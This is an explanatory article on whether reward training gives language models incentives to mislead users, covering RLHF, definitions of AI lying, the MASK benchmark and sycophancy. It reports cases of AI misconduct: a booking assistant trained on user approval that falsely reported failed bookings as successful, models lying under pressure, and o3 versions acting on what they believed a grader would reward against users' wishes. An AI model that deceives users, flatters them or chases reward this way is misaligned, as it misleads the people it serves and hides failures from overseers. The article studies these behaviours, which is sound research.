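# Whether reward training gives language models motives to mislead their users

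## What reward training is and why motives came into question

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Their answers are sometimes false. Many people reason that these falsehoods must be mistakes, because people lie when they stand to gain by it and a program gains nothing.

In Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* (2025), the computer scientist James Hendler defined lying as intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it. Hendler argued that an AI system cannot lie by that definition because it has no intentions. A 2023 article in The Conversation also concluded that ChatGPT can give false statements but cannot lie, because it cannot answer for its statements and offers no assurance that they are true. The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* (2024) describes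 how similar reasoning can lead to trust. Someone who distrusts the people around them may consider a chatbot a safer source on the grounds that it has no agenda or ill intentions. This matters most in practice because believing a chatbot is neutral gives people a reason to be less careful, whereas a user could accept Hendler's definition and stay on guard.

In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected to the whole debate over wording. He agreed that systems like ChatGPT have no opinions or feelings, but thought it more urgent that new users understand the danger, and preferred to tell them plainly that ChatGPT will lie. The wording still matters for blame, because legal penalties and social censure for lying often depend on an intention to deceive. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls it unclear how those standards will apply when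 an AI system generates the falsehood.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a booking assistant on the approval of simulated users. The assistant learned to tell them that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. The users could not see the failure, and they tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned an error.

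"Mistake" is an odd word for that message, because the training had favoured it over the truth. Training can do this because of the way companies make chatbots.

### The stages of making an assistant

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are largely random at first. Training slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and over millions of sentences the model starts to favour "right", "around" or "back".

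Pretraining teaches a language model to produce likely text, which includes popular misconceptions and fiction as well as facts. It doesn't make the model an assistant. The model may follow a question with another question, as web pages often do. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this as a mismatch between the objective of predicting the next piece of a web page and that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

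In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people or existing models write good answers to sample prompts, the texts a model responds to. The model learns to predict those answers as it earlier learned to predict web text. InstructGPT's fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts. At this point, the model can give many different answers to the same prompt, some more probable than others. The distribution over these answers before reward training is called the base policy.

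Reward training, which comes next, is fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that received higher scores, whoever or whatever gives the scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them according to its reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model examples of good answers, reward training specifies only how answers are scored, so any kind of answer that scores well can become more common, including kinds that nobody had in mind.

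### How human choices become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is reward training in which the scores come from human judgements. Later work has followed Ouyang and colleagues' version, and the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still sets out the same sequence of steps.

Reward training begins with people comparing a model's answers. Suppose a user asks what caused the First World War, and the model writes two answers. One confidently names a single cause, and the other weighs several and admits that historians disagree. A paid rater reads both and marks the better one. The mark doesn't show whether the rater checked the history, liked the tone or was short of time. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did this work, ranking four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

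*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that having a person score every answer during training would cost too much. Developers instead train a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. They train it until the gap between two answers' scores matches the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, equal scores mean even odds, a one-point gap means the higher-scored answer should be preferred about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap means about 88%. The score combines accuracy, tone, length and courtesy, each weighted by how much it swayed the raters.

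Any two of the InstructGPT contractors made the same choice about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their training fit the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers. A reward model therefore predicts approval, and it captures truth to the extent that truth affected what people approved of.

Next, the language model answers a new set of prompts that have no human labels, about 31,000 in the case of InstructGPT. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This process repeats for many rounds. No person rates these answers, so the training relies on a prediction of what people would have chosen.

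A reward model's predictions of what raters will like become less dependable as the answers depart from those the raters saw. With enough training, a language model can find text that the reward model scores highly but that people would not like at all. Developers guard against this with a drift penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model's probabilities move away from those of the base policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats the balance between reward and penalty as a measure of pressure. The lighter the penalty, the harder training can push the model towards high-scoring answers. The penalty limits how far the model moves but does not correct the direction, so if the reward favours some kind of false answer, the penalty will slow the change without reversing it.

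This does not show that reward training makes models less truthful overall. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built from. But the comparison covers supervised fine-tuning and reward training together, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward. Raters could also catch inventions on these tasks by checking the source text, which made honesty easier to reward.

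### Where the reward comes from

By 2025, human raters were one of several sources of reward. OpenAI says its reward signals are meant to measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the resulting model. For the question of misleading answers, the most important property of a source is how well it distinguishes true answers from false ones.

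Annotators are paid workers who follow instructions. Anthropic still uses them for "preference selection", which means choosing one response over another, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Annotators can recognise a false answer if they know the subject or have time to look it up. On a difficult legal question or a long piece of code, they may be able to judge the answer only by how it looks.

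User feedback comes from people using the product, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users are badly placed to judge truth because they often ask about things they do not know. Like the simulated customers of the booking assistant, they may also not see what the system did behind the scenes. A reward can therefore predict what users like very well and still be a poor measure of whether they were told the truth. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users would give a response a "Love" reaction. Over ten past updates, its forecasts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions among actual users. Yet its developers concluded that the signal, used alone, would mainly capture positive tone, and they recommended separate checks on factuality.

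A third source is another AI model, or the same one, acting as judge under written principles. Anthropic publishes such principles for its Claude models, and according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude itself uses them to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. In an earlier process that Anthropic described (quoted in Willison, 2024), Claude wrote several responses to a message and ranked them by how well they fitted a list of character traits, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. Unlike a thumbs-up button, written principles can put honesty above pleasantness. But an AI judge can only mark down falsehoods it recognises, and a judge built from the same model is likely to share some of that model's false beliefs.

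Of the ways to assign rewards, automatic tests track the truth most closely. A unit test runs a piece of code to check that it behaves as required, and a proof checker verifies each step of a mathematical proof. Shapira and colleagues distinguish sharply between these verifiable rewards and rewards learned from preferences. If a test gives high marks to wrong answers, someone has specified it badly, but a reward model that does so may accurately reflect what its raters preferred. Tests exist only for code, mathematics and other tasks with a checkable result, and testing a program doesn't check the message in which the model describes its work to the user. Most of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether a business plan is sound, has no test.

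### When the reward acts

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model produces a batch of answers, a separate procedure scores them, and the training program changes the model's parameters to make the better-scored behaviour more likely. The model never receives the score. Ringer (2023) therefore rejects the comparison of reward to a dog biscuit, which the model gets for doing something people like and then hopes to get again. Ringer instead compares training to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest. The breeder ends up with dogs that sit on command without ever having given one a biscuit. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the same point by comparing reward to a chisel that cuts habits of computation into a network.

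The distinction matters even more after release. A company normally deploys a model with fixed parameters. When a user asks a question, the model receives no score for its answer. A thumbs-up doesn't change the model that wrote the answer, though the company may use the click to train a later version. Some products have made this cycle much shorter. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* (2026) describes a coding model that the company trains on reward signals from live user interactions, producing a new version every five hours. Even then, the reward for an answer is used to train the next version.

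The everyday argument is therefore right that a chatbot normally gets nothing for deceiving the person it is talking to, but the argument's conclusion does not follow. If raters or users approved of certain false statements during training, the updates made statements of that kind more likely, and the tendency remains in the model's parameters after the scoring has stopped. That approval need not have benefited the model in any sense that a person would recognise.

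Reward training may or may not also lead the model to pursue approval. Ringer distinguishes two possibilities that talk of "getting reward" conflates. Training may strengthen a bad habit because people approved of its results. Or it may produce a model with an internal goal that closely tracks what an overseer would reward, and such a model might deceive to achieve that goal. Researchers cannot tell which has happened from scores alone. In an experiment that Ringer recounts, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right, although its training record had been equally consistent with "go to the coin" and "go right".

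There is some recent evidence for the second possibility. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive points in a reinforcement learning run. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader, the system that scores the model, would reward. Later versions followed these accounts more than earlier ones did, often against the stated wishes of users or developers. The result shows that a model can learn to act on what it believes will score well, even though it never receives a score. It does not measure how released chatbots behave, because the run had no safety training and the researchers planted the beliefs.

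### Three questions

Reward training can produce misleading statements wherever a false answer earns more reward than a true one. Measurements are needed to tell how often this happens in practice, and whether the pressures toward honesty in the same training outweigh it.

An incentive-shaped falsehood is a false or misleading statement that a model makes because training rewarded statements of that kind. A plain error reflects missing knowledge, as when a model gives the wrong date for a battle because its training text contained little about it. The two can look identical, and the difference matters only if it changes what to expect from the model next or how to correct the fault.

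Saying that a model has a "motive" for a misleading statement could mean that a history of reward explains the statement, that the model pursues approval and changes its methods when circumstances change, or that it feels a desire for something. Hendler's denial that AI systems have desires or intentions bears most directly on the third meaning, while the booking assistant already fits the first.

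## How a falsehood shaped by incentives differs from an error

Hendler's definition of lying requires an intention, so no one can call a chatbot's false answer a lie without first settling whether programs have intentions. Several researchers have therefore proposed definitions based on how a statement came about or what effect it has.

### Definitions that do not require a mind

*Truthful AI* defines an AI lie as a false statement "strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit", with little or no optimisation for truth. Under this definition, if training selected replies for some advantage they brought and hardly at all for their accuracy, a false reply can be a lie whether or not the model believed anything.

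Under a more exact definition, a falsehood is a lie if what the speaker would say across many different circumstances closely follows what benefits the speaker and barely follows the facts. The booking assistant fits this definition to the extent that it would report success whether or not the booking went through. *Truthful AI* points out that people show a weaker form of this pattern without deliberate deception, through self-serving biases. For example, someone may sincerely overrate their share of a joint project.

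For a model that has gone through reward training, the natural substitute for the "speaker's benefit" is whatever the training scored highly.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. This definition covers misleading statements that are literally true, as well as conduct without words. In one of their examples, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, learned to send troops to one place as a distraction while preparing an attack elsewhere. Some critics say that a language model only plays roles or predicts the next word. Park and colleagues reply that a model can still adopt deceptive roles, and that researchers can observe whether its outputs leave people with false beliefs.

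Their definition is too broad to separate the effects of reward from other causes. It counts imitating human text as an outcome other than truth, so it would include a pretrained model that repeats the popular belief that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis. Nobody rewarded the model for that claim, and it could have learned it because the claim is common in the training text. Calling a falsehood incentive-shaped requires evidence that reward training made statements of that kind more likely.

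The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to truth, and *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, whereas a salesperson who calls every car on the lot reliable ignores the truth and will be right about some of the cars. Whether bullshit also requires a hidden aim is disputed.

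Reward training seems more likely to produce bullshit, meaning claims made without regard for the truth, than lies. A reward would have to depend on the truth to make a model systematically say the opposite. A reward that simply rises with good news encourages the model to report good news whether or not it is true.

### Four tests

These definitions suggest four ways to tell a falsehood shaped by incentives from an error. All four rely on patterns across many answers, because a single false answer seldom shows what caused it.

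One test is whether the errors lean in the direction the reward favours. Errors that come from ignorance often scatter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. A shopping assistant that simply lacks information should overlook real features of a product as well as invent ones it doesn't have. If nearly all its errors make the product sound better, they lean towards what pleases customers. But errors can lean for other reasons. Pretraining text includes a great deal of advertising, so a model might overpraise products before any reward training. A lean is better evidence of the reward's influence if it is absent before reward training and appears during it.

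A more direct test is to change the reward. Researchers can train two copies of the same model identically, except that one copy's reward no longer favours the suspect answers. If that copy makes fewer false statements of the suspect kind, the reward was a cause of them. Only people who can train the model can run this test. The new reward might also teach the model facts or make it more cautious in general, so researchers need to check that its knowledge has stayed the same. They also need to start both copies from the base policy, because a habit that training has already instilled may survive a change of reward even if the original reward caused it. Even a clear result establishes only that the reward shaped the statements, not whether the model pursues approval.

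Researchers can also compare the statements with the model's operational belief, which is what they take the model to hold true based on its answers or probabilities when they ask neutrally. Suppose a model tells a house buyer that a house has no damp, but says that it does when someone asks for a plain reading of the same survey. Ignorance cannot explain the first answer, but the model might still have given it for reasons unrelated to reward, such as an instruction to play an estate agent.

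Reward can also shape a falsehood that the model believes. *Truthful AI* calls this "strategic delusion". If training rewards a model both for honesty and for a certain falsehood, the model can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. It would then repeat the falsehood even when asked neutrally, and the comparison would classify it as an honest mistake.

The remaining test is to change who is asking and see whether the answer changes. A model's knowledge of the date of a battle does not depend on the user, so if its answer varies with the user's opinions or ability to check it, ignorance alone does not explain the difference. *Truthful AI* warned that a system could tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a topic while telling the truth to anyone who might notice. However, answers may also vary because a user's remarks contain real evidence, or because the model imitates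 how people write for different audiences. Park and colleagues mention a finding that language models gave more inaccurate answers to users who seemed less educated, and they list it under imitation. The test also misses any falsehood that pleases everyone. For example, a false report that a booking succeeded would please almost any customer who could not see the failure.

The tests are more informative together, because most explanations that don't involve incentives account for only one or two of the patterns. For example, advertising in the training text could explain why a shopping assistant overpraises products, but not why it stops doing so when the reward changes.

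### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues turned the comparison with belief into a number. For each of a set of statements, they record the model's belief, a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is true, and the model's explicit claim, which is either yes or no. The Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

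Here M₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, M₀ is the average for those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "yes". An index near 0 means the claims depend closely on the beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements. The table shows three ways it might answer a user who asks about them.

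| Belief | Claims follow belief | Claims ignore belief | Claims reverse belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.1 | no | no | yes |
| Correlation r | 0.99 | 0.14 | −0.99 |
| Bullshit Index | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

When the model's claims follow its beliefs, M₁ is 0.85, M₀ is 0.15, s is about 0.354 and q is one half. The correlation is 0.7 / 0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99, and the index is about 0.01. If the model instead says yes, no, yes, no, M₁ is 0.55 and M₀ is 0.45, so the correlation falls to about 0.14 and the index rises to about 0.86.

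A model that consistently states the opposite of what it believes gets the same low index as one that reports its beliefs, because the index measures indifference to truth and a consistent liar is not indifferent. A low index is therefore a sign of honesty only if the correlation between the model's beliefs and its statements is positive.

The index is also undefined for a model that says yes to everything, because there are no "no" claims to average, even though a model that praises every product is about as indifferent to truth as a model can be. The index can be low for a model that says yes to almost everything. If the model in the example says yes to the first three statements and no to the last, the index is only 0.35, although the model has affirmed a statement it considered 80% likely to be false.

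The index uses only explicit claims, so it does not capture paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. For example, an adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns and omitting its high risks.

The measure of belief is also open to challenge. Liang and colleagues ask the model each question in multiple-choice form and measure its belief by the probability it assigns to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its response. This shows how the model would answer in that format, but it might answer differently in open conversation or after working through the evidence at length.

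Reward training can also alter these probabilities. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right. Kalai and colleagues note that models may depart from this pattern after reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues found a higher index after RLHF, but part of that increase could come from changes in the probabilities used to calculate it.

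### The MASK benchmark

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask the model to state in words what it thinks, instead of using first-token probabilities. Their benchmark, a standard set of test questions, has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a factual question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

The researchers first give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as drafting a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions to check that the model's answers are consistent. A second language model reads all the replies and records what each one asserts. In some examples, the prompt itself supplies the relevant fact, and the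 researchers assume the model knows it.

Ren and colleagues count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts a belief that the model expressed consistently in response to neutral questions. A model that gives the same false answer in both settings is inaccurate but honest. If a model's neutral answers conflict, it has no belief to contradict and so cannot lie by this definition. This scoring separates ignorance from lying, but it relies on another model to interpret the replies. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

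The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement was true. Its admissions matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. The model could usually identify its own false statements once the pressure was gone, which would be hard to explain if it had simply not known the truth.

In early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that the share of examples on which ten leading models lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). If the lies came from gaps in knowledge, the more accurate models should have lied less. Ren and colleagues concluded that high honesty scores probably result more from design decisions and fine-tuning than from what a model learns in pretraining.

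The top scores have since risen. In October 2026, honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard ranged from about 42 to 96. The score is the percentage of examples without a lie. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%.

The rise has not been steady. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to assert claims it knew to be false when the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) included instructions to do so and it judged the harm to be low. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a project preview from June 2026, covers seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern of greater accuracy without greater honesty, but two were far more honest than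 their training computation would predict.

*Smarter models lie less* objects that the leaderboard counts everything except a lie as a success, so a model can raise its score by becoming evasive or inconsistent. A model that refused every request would score 100. In the online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators defended this choice by arguing that a model that always evades has told no lies. Scale Labs puts the share of evasive answers and missing beliefs at roughly 25% to 35%, depending on the model. It also discloses that contributors wrote the prompts to trip up seven particular models from 2024, which may make the test harder for those and closely related models than for later ones.

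Reward can discourage lying as well as encourage it, and some developers now train against the behaviour that the benchmark measures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using a language model to judge the severity of undesirable behaviour and lowering the reward accordingly. The company lists deception among the harmful tendencies it tests for, and measures it with a modified version of MASK, so its figures are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

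MASK counts a statement as a lie when it contradicts the model's operational belief, but the benchmark does not identify why the model lied. Some prompts explicitly ask for the falsehood, including about half of those that request disinformation. A model may comply because its training rewarded following instructions. That is an effect of reward, but it differs from learning that falsehoods please the user. To distinguish these causes, researchers would have to run the same prompts on versions of a model trained with different rewards.

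### Confident guessing

A guess is harder to classify. When a model makes up a birthday it hasn't learned, the answer doesn't contradict any belief the model holds, so it looks like a plain error.

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce many such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes. Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn, such as a birthday that appears only once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to give false answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays. Models also fail for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

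A model that doesn't know an answer could say "I don't know", so lack of knowledge does not explain why it guesses. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 40% chance of being right is then worth 0.4 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance is worth more than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

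They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the guess with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, and the model does better to abstain. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

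Whether incentives shape a false guess depends on how well the scorer can recognise it. If the scorer has the correct answers, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know". The reward favours answering because some guesses will be right, and the false answers are a by-product. If the scorer is a rater who cannot check, a confident falsehood may score higher than an admission of ignorance, so the reward favours the falsehood itself. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this happens in RLHF, because annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers and reward models learn this preference from them. A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing when the scorer has the correct answers, but it does nothing when the scorer cannot tell which answers are wrong.

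Whether a falsehood comes from incentives or from error, the user gets little warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Answers that expressed no doubt were still wrong 40.2% of the time, so readers could not rely on a confident tone. When a question left out something essential, such as which person it was about, only 5.7% of the attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap.

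The scoring argument explains why guessing would raise a model's score, but it does not establish how much of the guessing in released models is due to scoring. Benchmarks test finished models, and their scores affect training only if developers optimise for them or use them to choose between versions. Developers have a strong commercial reason to do so, since the scores appear in comparisons of models. Still, Kalai and colleagues did not train matched models under two scoring rules to see how the amount of guessing changed.

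Released models differ in how often they guess. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was about the same.

A difference in how often two models guess or abstain does not show that they had different rewards, because they may also differ in their pretraining text, supervised fine-tuning and knowledge. A developer can teach a model to abstain through examples in supervised fine-tuning, without changing the reward. A model may also guess because it overestimates what it knows, which would be an ordinary error about its own knowledge.

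Measures of guessing can also mislead readers about how often a model states falsehoods. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It reports the share of questions that a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, out of those it fails to answer correctly. Suppose two models each give 12 wrong answers to 100 questions, so a user would hear the same number of falsehoods from both. One gets 80 right and abstains on 8, so its rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The other gets 40 right and abstains on 48, so its rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%.

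Guessing also produces some correct answers, as it did for Mythos 5.1. Whether a company prefers guessing or abstaining depends on how harmful it thinks a wrong answer is, and that judgement can influence the reward, the fine-tuning examples or the choice of which version to release. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train copies of the same base policy with and without a penalty for wrong answers and compare how often each copy declined to answer.

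## How rewarding approval increases agreement with false beliefs

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does but aren't sure. Muscle cannot turn into fat, so a model that says it can is being sycophantic, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues used questions like this to work out how reward training could make such answers more common. They start with raters choosing between two answers and end with the trained model's behaviour.

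Rewarding approval increases agreement with false beliefs through reward tilt, the amount by which a reward model scores answers that endorse a user's false belief above answers that correct it. A positive tilt favours agreement over correction.

### From raters' choices to reward tilt

The usual formula for training a reward model, under which a one-point gap means a 73% preference, is the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

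P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Solving for the difference gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of the preference. If raters prefer the agreeing answer about muscle 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

Only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, can teach the reward model to score agreeing answers higher, as a group, than correcting ones. When raters choose between two agreeing answers, the reward model may learn to favour the clearer one, but this does not create a tilt towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias on a prompt by averaging, over all mixed pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. They weight the answers by how often the base policy would write them. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the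 average reward tilt.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative tilt, meaning that their average log-odds of winning is below zero. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and win 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of comparisons. But their average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−3.89), or about −0.02, because the dangerous answers' log-odds are negative enough to outweigh the slightly positive log-odds of the mild ones.

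Collecting more ratings does not remove this kind of bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that independent errors tend to cancel when many judgements are combined, but a systematic shift in what raters prefer persists and enters the reward model. Balancing the topics does not remove it either, because raters might favour whichever side the user takes. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a dispute could therefore still train a reward model to score agreement highly.

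### From reward tilt to behaviour

If reward training finds the best possible balance between high scores and the drift penalty, the result has an exact form:

trained probability of an answer = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the drift penalty is lighter, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training changes the probabilities of answers that the base policy could already give.

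Suppose raters slightly prefer agreement, so every agreeing answer about muscle scores 0.20 above every correcting one, and β is 5. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7. If the model endorsed the false belief 30% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing rise from 3:7 to about 8.2:7, so it now agrees about 54% of the time.

A model that endorsed the belief only 1% of the time started with odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by the same factor gives odds of 2.7 to 99, so the model now agrees about 2.7% of the time. The table gives results for other starting points and pressures, with the same 55% preference.

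| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 36% |
| 30% | 34% | 54% | 96% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 99.8% |

Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement is proportional to the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the user's false belief multiplied by the share that correct it. This product is largest when the model agrees and corrects equally often, and close to zero when it nearly always does one or the other. An uncertain model is therefore more susceptible to this change than one that confidently knows the correct answer.

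Under strong enough pressure, even the model that started at 1% agrees more than a third of the time. Knowledge protects a model only to the extent that it affects what the model tells users who hold the false belief. A model might answer a neutral question about muscle correctly every time and still agree with three in ten users who suggest the wrong answer, in which case its starting point for this calculation would be 30%.

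The main theorem covers any behaviour that can be measured in each answer, such as agreement, length or hedging:

average after training − average before = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Cov is the covariance under the base policy, that is, over the answers the model gives before training. Training therefore increases a behaviour exactly when the answers that show more of it tend to have a larger exponential weight.

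When the pressure, β, is weak, the exponential weight rises almost in a straight line with the reward, so the kind of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common. When the pressure is strong, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correcting answer in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. The average score is then 1 for agreeing answers and 0.05 for correcting answers. At β = 1, the average weight is 2.7 for agreeing answers and 2.5 for correcting answers, so agreement grows. At β = 2, the average weights are 7.4 and about 221, so agreement shrinks. The reverse can happen if the rare high scorer is an unusually charming agreeing answer.

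### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user objected to the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. They generated 128 answers to each prompt, telling the model to support the user in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored all the answers with public reward models.

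The reward models gave answers that agreed with the user the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three models, though their sizes were very different, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

On the remaining 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward models favoured correction. Reward training on these questions should therefore teach models to correct people more often than to agree with them. Favouring agreement on the other 30% to 40% is still a serious fault in a signal that developers use to improve answers.

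The researchers tested the effect of the tilt with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This favors high-scoring answers more strongly as N grows, without changing the model's parameters. In an extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, a model that agrees 30% of the time would have an agreeing answer selected from four attempts 76% of the time, because only one of the four has to agree. If every correcting answer scored higher instead, the selected answer would agree only when all four did, which happens 0.8% of the time.

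As the theory predicts, the selected answers became more sycophantic as N grew on prompts with a positive tilt, and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt. Some of this follows from the arithmetic, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the answers. The result is still informative because the tilt was measured on answers that one model was instructed to write, yet it predicted how sycophancy would change in another model's ordinary answers.

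The weak point of the measurement is its use of answers that a model was told to write in support of the user. A model given that instruction may also write more warmly or assertively, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models might have been responding to the style. They did not control for length or sentiment. Style can matter, since Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* (2026) that reward models became worse at picking the correct answer when it opened with an admission of uncertainty. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of false belief, such as one in which the user guesses that the assistant's favourite colour is blue.

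Fein and colleagues' test is less open to this objection because they varied the user's message instead of the style of the answers. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, four recent reward models favoured it on 24% to 58% of these questions, and an older one favoured it on 63%.

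Some of these reversals may be noise. The older model favoured a correct suggestion only 60% of the time, even though it had ranked the same answer first before the user suggested it, so almost any change to the prompt seems to have changed its rankings. Noise doesn't explain the results for a newer model from AllenAI, which favoured correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58% of the time.

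### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides earlier evidence that human preferences contribute to the tilt toward agreement. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which these features make up the score, to estimate how much each feature swayed the crowdworkers when the others were equal.

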